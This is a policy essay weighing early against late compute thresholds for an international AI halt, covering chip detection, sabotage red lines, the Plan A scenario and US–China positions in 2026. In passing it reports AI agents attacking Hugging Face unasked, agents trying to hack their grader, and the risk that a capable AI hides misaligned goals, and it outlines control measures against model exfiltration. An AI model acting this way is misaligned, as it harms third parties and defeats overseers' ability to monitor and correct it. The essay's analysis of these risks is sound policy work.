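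Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself, roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such discovery could make a safe limit unsafe with little warning. This is why the draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as training, and lets its technical body change the limits at short notice. The limit could stay where it was if the research ban worked perfectly, but if some research continued despite the ban, the limit would have to fall over time, and states would face repeated demands to give up training runs that had been legal the year before.

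### Small runs and hidden chips

Large training runs are easier to detect than small ones. MIRI concedes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, and says it gave this difference little weight when choosing its limits.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building and shows up in satellite images. A site with 1,000 uses cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In a test they cite, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all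 four below. If a state tries to hide its chips, they can't rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Enough chips may be missing to fill such a site. Of about 20 million leading AI chips, researchers have traced nearly 16 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would still leave around a million unaccounted for. At the rate MIRI assumes, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day and could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ in a year.

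This weakens the case for an early threshold less than it first seems to. A violator gains a decisive advantage only by reaching the dangerous level, and a run just above an early threshold gets it only slightly closer. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the hidden site would need more than three years, or the violator would have to build a larger site that others could see. The problem becomes serious when better algorithms let a small site reach the dangerous level. A late threshold would be no easier to enforce then, because the dangerous run would be just as hard to see.

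States outside the agreement are a separate problem, since they have no need to hide. Finke considers a state that was far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, which would put it roughly level with the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members who want to stay ahead would have to anticipate such a project or be able to resume training within that time.

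### Models that already exceed the limit

An early threshold can't recall models that developers have already released. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so a violator would start from the best of these rather than from a model trained under the limit. The September proposal puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the best private ones, so if governments destroyed the private models, they would set violators back by only that much. Each new open release before an agreement shortens the breakout time that any threshold can provide.

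MIRI's cap on post-training is meant to contain this. Governments can't stop people from using a released model, but they might stop anyone from improving it substantially. Developers are also looking for ways to make released models resist retraining. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this work mostly assumes attackers with less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A state that could retrain a model in secret might use more compute than the original training did. Even the legal allowance of 10²³ FLOP exceeds what these defences are built for, since it is about 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

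### Red lines backed by sabotage

Catching a violator early helps only if somebody can then stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the United States and China each threatening to sabotage any project by the other that might upset the balance of power. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and escalate to physical attacks if necessary. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated research by thousands of AI systems as one red line. He expects such a project to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt.

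MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) criticizes this plan, arguing that a red line at automated research comes as late as possible and leaves hardly any time to respond. AI takes over research gradually, so it would also be hard to tell when a rival had crossed the line, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign intelligence services know even less. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI replies that a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

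MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project, because developers can restore a saved version of a damaged model and chips are spread across many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI would prefer red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can watch. That supports an early threshold, but threats to enforce an early threshold are less believable. A government might bomb a data centre to prevent superintelligence, but it is unlikely to do so over a training run smaller than those used for models that anyone can download.

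Milder penalties such as sanctions would be more believable, and they can work if there is enough time. If the state in the earlier example lost only 5 instead of 20 when caught, the gap would have to be nearly 14 months instead of eight. That still assumes the project ends once inspectors find it, which sanctions may not achieve.

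## The case for a later threshold

Some people who want AI development to slow or stop think an early threshold would waste the chance to halt it. They assume that any halt will be short or will eventually break down, so they would wait until AI is close to dangerous, when each month of delay does more good. The problem with waiting is that AI also promises the largest strategic advantage at that point.

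### The pause debate of 2023

A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. Later that year, researchers and campaigners who all thought AI dangerous debated the idea, and nobody defended the six-month version, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account. Companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so they would have lost little. Chips would also have kept improving. When the pause ended, developers would have used the better chips all at once, replacing several small advances with a large one that is harder to study and correct. People in the field call this a compute overhang.

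Supporters of a "surgical pause" want leading AI companies to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. The pause would last slightly less time than the companies' lead over the nearest careless rival. If Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China was two years behind, they would pause for a little under two years. A single leading company could do this on its own. But the plan requires knowing how near the danger is and how long the lead is, and supporters advise very conservative guesses about both. A conservative guess about the danger means stopping well short of it, which brings the surgical pause somewhat closer to an early threshold.

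Others wanted a "conditional pause", in which developers stop based on tests of finished models. A developer might have to stop when a model could, with 80% reliability, do 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and keep running without help. The developer could resume after showing that the danger would not arise. Supporters expected broad agreement because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and nobody has to give up anything on the day the rule takes effect. The company commitments of 2024 and the conditional AI safety treaty follow the same logic. These advantages make it easier to get a late threshold adopted, without making it easier to comply with later.

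### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The idea of stopping late returned in much more detail in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's imagined history of the years to 2040. The group of forecasters, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

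The same blogger, who wrote a little of the scenario himself, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments find almost all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s they let companies train better models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans. Guards search people entering and leaving the data centres, the outside connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling stays in place while the human-level AIs work out how to build one safely.

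Under Plan A, states agree early but begin their long stop late. The shared ceiling partly answers the strategic objection, because neither country is far ahead when the stop begins, but each still has a reason to break away. In the scenario's default forecast, only about two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence, far less than the breakout time of two to three years proposed in September 2026. That forecast is for development at full speed, and a project on hidden chips would be far slower. The greater danger is a government that openly leaves the agreement and races using its own declared data centres.

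The scenario's answer is to build China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could easily reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from capturing them. Governments seem unlikely to accept this bargain. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

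Several people who replied to the group's announcement wanted an earlier and stricter stop. One, who had worked on the scenario for months, would restrict the supply of chips instead of building more data centres, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another would also ban researchers from spreading new discoveries, because a better algorithm might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their AI research so that everyone can check it. The group replied that a much longer stop "might even be better than Plan A", but it prefers Plan A because it doubts that an agreement would last long enough and thinks more capable AI would help with safety.

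### Time with capable models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares working on the safety of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so they revealed little about how later ones might go wrong. Today's models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

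AI may also do much of the research itself. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could work out in a decade how to make a superintelligence share human values. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

A late halt could yield more safety research than an early one, even though governments would be more tempted to break it. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's halt yields one unit of useful safety research if it comes early and ten if it comes late, when AI does most of the work. If governments are certain to respect the early halt, the late one yields more on average as long as the chance that they respect it is above 10%. If AI only doubles the researchers' output, that chance has to be above 50%. Someone who doubts that governments would respect a late halt therefore needs to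 expect a very large speedup from AI to prefer a late threshold.

Those numbers don't account for what happens when a halt fails. Governments that ignore an early threshold could still try again before the danger point, but they may not get another chance if they ignore a late one.

AI systems that do safety research also have to be honest, and how to make AI honest is part of what they are supposed to find out. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this problem. Plan A would start with whatever useful work people can get from imperfect systems under guard, and use it to make those systems more trustworthy before relying on them for the hardest questions. One critic of the plan thinks the only safety research worth doing is theoretical work that needs hardly any computing power, so in his view waiting for better models gains nothing.

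### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also prefers a late pause, because people die while the world waits for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he expects superintelligence to cure disease and reverse ageing.

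His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. With 40 years left on average, roughly one person in forty dies each year. Ignoring smaller effects, another year's wait is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than a fortieth, for example from 80% to above 82%. Unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow, his best delay is usually less than ten years.

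In this model, a year of delay leads to about as many deaths whenever it happens, so the delay should come when safety research is moving fastest. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment. His pause could come even later than a late halt threshold, because the system would largely exist already.

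Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic sees it as a set of excuses for a small group who would let 97% of humanity die so that the other 3% could live longer. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the level of risk below which life expectancy would rise, not an acceptable level of risk, and that his fuller models take other considerations into account. The essay counts only the interests of people alive today, and in the version he posted to an online forum, Bostrom stresses that other important factors bear on the question. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a far longer delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

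The surgery comparison is also least helpful on rivalry, the issue that matters most for a halt threshold. A government that pauses with AGI almost ready has to trust that its rival is pausing too, whereas a patient can postpone an operation without worrying about a rival.

### Stronger evidence

Supporters of the conditional pause expected the evidence of danger to become clearer as models improved, making governments more willing to pause, and to pause for longer. Events in 2026 partly support this view. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei describes agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The incident and AI's growing part in building its successors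 changed his mind about slowing down.

Evidence that makes the danger clearer will often make the advantage clearer too. A government could see the Hugging Face attack as a warning or as a demonstration of what such agents might do to an enemy. In the earlier example of one more generation, the chance of a decisive result rose much faster than the chance of a catastrophe, so better evidence of both would have made the state more determined to continue.

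The most dangerous systems might also show the least evidence of danger. Kokotajlo notes that a capable AI with the wrong goals may realise it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to. He uses this to explain why safety will take years, but it also means that a threshold based on visible misbehaviour could miss the danger. One based on abilities would at least not depend on the system's honesty about its goals.

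### A lead that runs out

A country that stops alone uses up its lead, and once its rivals have caught up it can't stop again without falling behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and use American algorithms. On that estimate, if the United States stopped now for a year, it would have no lead left when AI began to automate research.

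This argument is weaker against an international halt, because an agreement that binds everyone doesn't use up anybody's lead while everyone complies. But agreements don't last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them. The blog gives two other reasons to end a halt within a decade or two. Training needs less computing power over time, until somebody can build a dangerous system on equipment too small to find, and a violator may have hidden some chips. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

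That last figure may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 5% of leading AI chips would still be untraced after a thorough search, more than three times as many. A hidden project would also benefit from the research that Plan A requires companies to publish, and could steal better models than would exist under an early threshold.

A long halt also adds to the compute overhang. Kokotajlo warns that if states stopped just before automated research and their agreement later collapsed, they might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times more computing power. Halts at any level have this problem, but an early halt that lasts until safety research is finished would probably have to be longer. Restricting chip production would reduce the overhang but require a much more intrusive agreement.

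Racing towards a late threshold could shrink the American lead. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign state, so China might obtain superhuman systems soon after the United States built them. If American companies improved their security while slowing down, they might have a larger lead when they reached that level.

### After a halt that found nothing

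If states stopped early and nothing bad happened, the public would have no simple way to tell whether the halt had prevented a disaster or had never been needed. Companies could point to the revenue and medical advances lost because of it. If a second halt became necessary five years later, governments might remember the first as a mistake. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and stopping too early is an obvious example.

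The AI Futures Project expects the opposite, that an early slowdown would set a precedent that makes later ones easier and would teach regulators how to run them. During the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that supposedly temporary restrictions, such as the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground, have become permanent. He meant this as an argument against pausing, because an AI pause might outlast its purpose, but it also suggests that people don't always abandon a restriction once the first fear has passed. How much a false alarm damages later warnings probably depends on whether governments presented the first halt as a precaution or as a response to a proven danger.

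### Slowing down instead of stopping

In August 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In response, the AI Futures Project proposed four measures that the United States could impose on its own companies and later extend to other countries.

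The simplest option is a complete pause. Companies would spend all their computing power running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this mainly as a stopgap until the government has something better ready.

The government could then require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving their models. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all of what they did with the 25%. A company that used that share to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors.

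Alternatively, a rule could let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. As long as AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule would barely hold companies back. Once AI speeds up its own development, the nine-month delay would become a serious handicap. People who doubt this will ever happen have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to have little effect.

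The group prefers a ceiling on risk, though it is the hardest measure to run. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow an average of 1% a month. Three companies each running that risk would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. The group itself calls this ceiling enormously high. In its example, full speed carries a 75% risk, and 40% is the lowest risk the United States can reach while staying ahead of China.

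The group wants most of the delay to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. Fixed shares of computing power do this poorly because most of the delay they produce comes while AI is still fairly weak. The nine-month rule takes effect later. A ceiling on risk would let companies move quickly while it was safe and slow them when it wasn't, but it depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them to find little risk.

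The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the milestone it calls the Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start today, but all of them want a moderate trial now. They acknowledge that their own preference for waiting is risky, because a government that planned to act at the Automated Coder might change its mind, or people might not agree that the milestone had arrived until more dangerous ones had passed.

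Amodei also wants to slow AI development, but not stop it. His September essay proposes that companies give independent evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify it. He opposes any slowdown that would help China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The newspaper also notes that his company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

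Amodei (2026) took a firmer position in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate, so leading the race to raise everyone else's is not worthwhile. Amodei's promise would leave the decision to stop with a company that has much to lose by stopping, whereas a halt threshold would commit governments in advance to act on a measurement.

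## The case that an early threshold restricts AI too soon

Supporters of a late threshold want developers to stop eventually, but many governments, companies and researchers don't want them to stop at all, at least on present evidence. They object most to an early threshold because it would end training while the systems are still useful and have done little harm.

### Washington and Beijing

The two governments whose consent matters most both rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September 2026. President Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that won't happen (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributes this refusal to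 competition with China, in which he thinks light regulation keeps America ahead. Trump's allies call the executives' fears overblown or self-serving. Garekar thinks major legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

If Trump literally believes that AI will decide which country wins, it may be too late for an early threshold. But politicians also talk about winning at trade and in space, so his slogan about winning is weak evidence of what his government expects AI to do.

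Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei on 14 September, saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI and calling for open and inclusive development. Amodei had asked for continued restrictions on chip sales to China as well as a slowdown, and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the chip restrictions as what Beijing objected to. A Chinese spokeswoman has also urged countries not to form exclusive groups in AI governance, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. Amodei's plan begins with an agreement among democracies, so Beijing can easily read it as containment. An equal limit on the United States and China would be a different offer, but neither government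 has made it.

Trump and Xi Jinping both sounded somewhat softer at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he called AI "almost completely good" with some bad elements that need careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). In his speech, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi described AI as an engine of growth and encouraged its broad application. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when he met Trump that day, Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary later said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, the American state broadcaster,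 notes that no written statement included this.

None of these statements would slow training. Neither would the communication channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), or the voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. The accord calls for them to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps would not limit the size of the models the companies train.

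Chinese advisers came closer to accepting a limit at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. That criterion would set a very late threshold. One difficulty with it, raised by the session's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, is that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests.

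American policy could change faster than Chinese policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November's elections, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. One Democratic representative has already called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But the roundup also describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip export controls, the measure Beijing resents most. Congress could therefore become more open to a halt while making China less willing to join one.

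### A technology that spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that AI is about to transform the balance of power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them, and hospitals and courts have good reasons to be slower still.

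On this view, society will have time to notice harms and respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and accidents, and they oppose policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. Such policies are hard to enforce, and they make everyone depend on those organisations. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make its ordinary problems worse.

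Slow adoption is a better reason to discount some dangers than others. A country can't gain a large economic advantage from AI until its firms use it, but a system can cause harm without anyone adopting it. Hürriyet Daily News notes that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites that included an Australian government portal, which didn't require anyone outside the company to change how they worked. An AI that improved its successors inside a company's own data centre would also not depend on adoption by hospitals or other outside users.

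If firms need decades to absorb the models they already have, they would also lose little from a few years without better ones. Critics who say both that adoption is slow and that a halt would forgo enormous benefits have to explain which benefits depend on the newest models.

### What a limit would cost

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Bostrom estimates that 62 million people die each year. If a much better AI could prevent most of those deaths, a halt could do great harm, but it would be responsible only for the deaths that the forbidden models would have prevented.

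Some important scientific systems are small enough to be legal even under a strict cap. By one estimate, AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, several hundred times less than the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. ESM3, a later model that designs new proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ and would slightly exceed it. The cap would most restrict general-purpose models, which help with many kinds of research at once.

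A second complaint is that regulators base limits on models that soon become outdated. When European legislators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. The limit was meant for exceptional models but had come to cover ordinary ones, and a halt threshold that did the same would forbid products that dozens of companies could make. MIRI has the opposite worry, that better algorithms will make a fixed limit too loose, and both problems require someone to keep revising the number.

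Open-model advocates distrust whoever would decide what AI companies can build. Mozilla's 2023 "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness", signed by the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng among others, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors and a technical body would decide which companies could build what, and whoever influenced them could use safety as a reason to block a competitor.

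A limit could also freeze the ranking of firms and states, depending on where it is set. If the cap is below the frontier and companies may keep selling their existing models, the leaders own products that no newcomer may legally match, which amounts to a monopoly granted by treaty. China would have the same complaint, because American companies would keep the stronger models. If the cap is above the frontier, the leaders stop when they reach it and everyone else can catch up, so the leaders object instead. A cap below the frontier, which protects best against cheating, is therefore also the one that most favours incumbents.

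### GPT-2 and the six-month pause

Opponents of an early threshold can point to GPT-2 as a case where a warning came too soon. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many researchers thought the fear was exaggerated or the decision was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and two students at Brown University built their own copy in August with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

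The GPT-2 episode shows how badly developers can misjudge the danger of a model they have just built. By common estimates, GPT-2 took slightly more than 10²¹ FLOP to train, so the lowest threshold in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have stopped it. A halt at that point would have prevented all the larger models built since, along with any benefits from them, to avoid harms that GPT-2 was too weak to cause.

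But OpenAI never proposed a halt. It delayed a release by nine months, kept training larger models, and described the delay as an experiment in responsible publication. The harms it predicted did arrive with better models. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions because it was receiving so many AI-written stories. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but roughly four years early, which is a serious error for a threshold. How much that matters depends on how much is lost during a halt and how long the halt lasts.

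In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It described an out-of-control race and asked whether people should risk machines flooding the news with propaganda, automating all jobs, or taking control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed it. No laboratory paused, and six months later none of these outcomes had occurred.

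The lack of a catastrophe in the six months without a pause is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. The signatories wanted time to develop safety rules before the next generation of models, and they didn't predict a catastrophe within six months. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that it wasn't training GPT-5. A pause would have prevented almost nothing, good or bad, so going without one didn't test whether the signatories' concerns were justified.

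The letter does show how a vague trigger and mixed motives can discredit a warning. It gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company the same year. Xinhua notes that in September 2026 Musk and Altman both agreed with Amodei that companies should slow down. Trump's allies could call that self-serving too. Still, it is hard to say the 2023 signatories were wrong about the direction of events when the heads of the companies now share much of their concern.

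Both cases also come from a world where no catastrophe has happened, which makes every past warning look premature. That record can show that developers overestimated particular models, but not that they will overestimate the next one.

### A ban among disclosure rules

Legislators who consider a compute limit will compare it with the laws they know, and MIRI's draft is both lower and much harsher.

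| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces its risks and reports serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes a safety report and reports critical incidents, and a company with revenue above $500 million also publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

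The draft would forbid training runs a hundred times smaller than those that California only asks developers to report on. GPT-4, which the public has used since 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so building it again by the same method would be illegal. The ban would also affect start-ups and universities, which could afford a run costing around a million dollars and are deliberately exempt from California's heaviest duties.

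Even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was hard to pass. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. SB 53, passed a year later, requires less. A politician who remembers that fight would see a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP as far beyond what colleagues would vote for.

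However, legal precedent is poor evidence of where danger begins. Legislators chose these numbers partly based on what they could pass, and they wanted to require paperwork from only a few large companies. No law sets a level at which training must stop. An early threshold set above the frontier, such as 10²⁷ or 10²⁸, would look much less extreme beside the existing laws, but it would lose the safety margin MIRI wants from a low one.

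### How proponents answer

Supporters of an early threshold reply first that a halt can allow harmless uses. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for fields judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A protein model like ESM3 could qualify, though biological models might also help someone design a weapon. Exceptions weaken the objection that a halt blocks medicine, but they give even more discretion to the body that grants them.

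They also point out that people could keep using existing models. A columnist for Semafor argues that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided that companies build more data centres. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", because people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. This reply works best for an agreement that limits training but not chips. The September proposal caps chips, so it would give up some of the growth the columnist describes.

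Their third answer is that a halt must look premature to come in time. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The frontier then advances twelvefold a year in equivalent compute. A threshold set at 100 times the equivalent compute of today's best model would seem very distant to the diplomats who proposed it, but developers would reach it in about 22 months, roughly as long as an agreement might take to come into force.

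The arithmetic explains why waiting for an obvious danger is risky, but someone could have used the same calculation in 2019 to argue for stopping AI at GPT-2. It shows that a threshold has to be agreed well before the frontier reaches it, but not how far beyond today's models the danger lies. Supporters need separate evidence for that, such as tests of what current systems can do or measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development. Without it, an opponent can accept that halts take years to arrange but deny that the work needs to start now.

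## Do states accept limits more readily before an advantage is in sight?

A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power in ten years has a reason to refuse a limit today, even if the next generation of models offers little advantage.

### Counting the whole path

In the example of one more generation, a state at the early threshold saw a 2% chance of a decisive result and a 1% chance of catastrophe in the next step, and it stopped. Suppose it instead counts every generation that breaking the agreement would make possible, and estimates a 30% chance of the prize and a 6% chance of catastrophe over the whole path. With the same values as before (100 for the prize or a catastrophe, 5 for the agreement's collapse), continuing has an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 11, so the state refuses to stop at the early threshold too. At the late threshold the gain was 30 and the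 loss 10, so moving the threshold earlier only lowers the net gain from continuing from 20 to 19. The state would stop at the early threshold only if it valued the loss from the agreement's collapse above 24, whereas a value just above 1 was enough when it looked one step ahead.

This doesn't take unusual foresight. A government only has to believe what AI companies say about where their models are heading.

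An early threshold can still help if politicians have short horizons, but only while the prize is distant. Suppose a government gives less weight to later generations of AI because they will arrive under somebody else. Continuing to the next generation alone leaves it 4 points worse off, while the later ones add 23 points, 28 from the prize minus 5 from catastrophe. The government therefore stops if it gives the later generations less than about 17% of their full weight. If the prize is ten years away, discounting the future by 16% a year is enough. If it is two years away, the discount would have to be almost 60% a year, which is hard to imagine even just before an election.

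The 30% figure also depends on the state that breaks the agreement keeping the whole prize, but its rival would resume training too. Suppose 30% is the chance that one of the two wins, and that losing to the rival would be as bad as a catastrophe. If both are equally likely to win, the chance of the prize and the risk of losing cancel out. Only the 11 points for catastrophe and collapse remain, so the state stops. It would continue only if it expected to be the winner in more than about 68% of the cases where one of them wins. An early threshold helps because it gives the rival more time to respond. With a late threshold, a violator would need only a short dash, and its odds could be much better than 68%.

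Uncertainty about who would win therefore makes states more willing to accept limits, but uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all helps less than one might expect. A government that sees a 50% chance that AI leads to nothing and a 50% chance that it offers a 60% shot at dominance still has a 30% chance of dominance overall, and refuses to halt. It halts only if its overall estimate falls below 11%.

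Looking ahead also makes agreements harder to reach. Fearon argued in a 1998 article that states that care about the distant future keep agreements more easily, because they have more to lose from retaliation, but bargain harder over the terms, because they will have to live with them for longer. If a halt lasted until safety research was finished, states would have to live with any bad terms for a long time.

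### Bans on weapons of doubtful value

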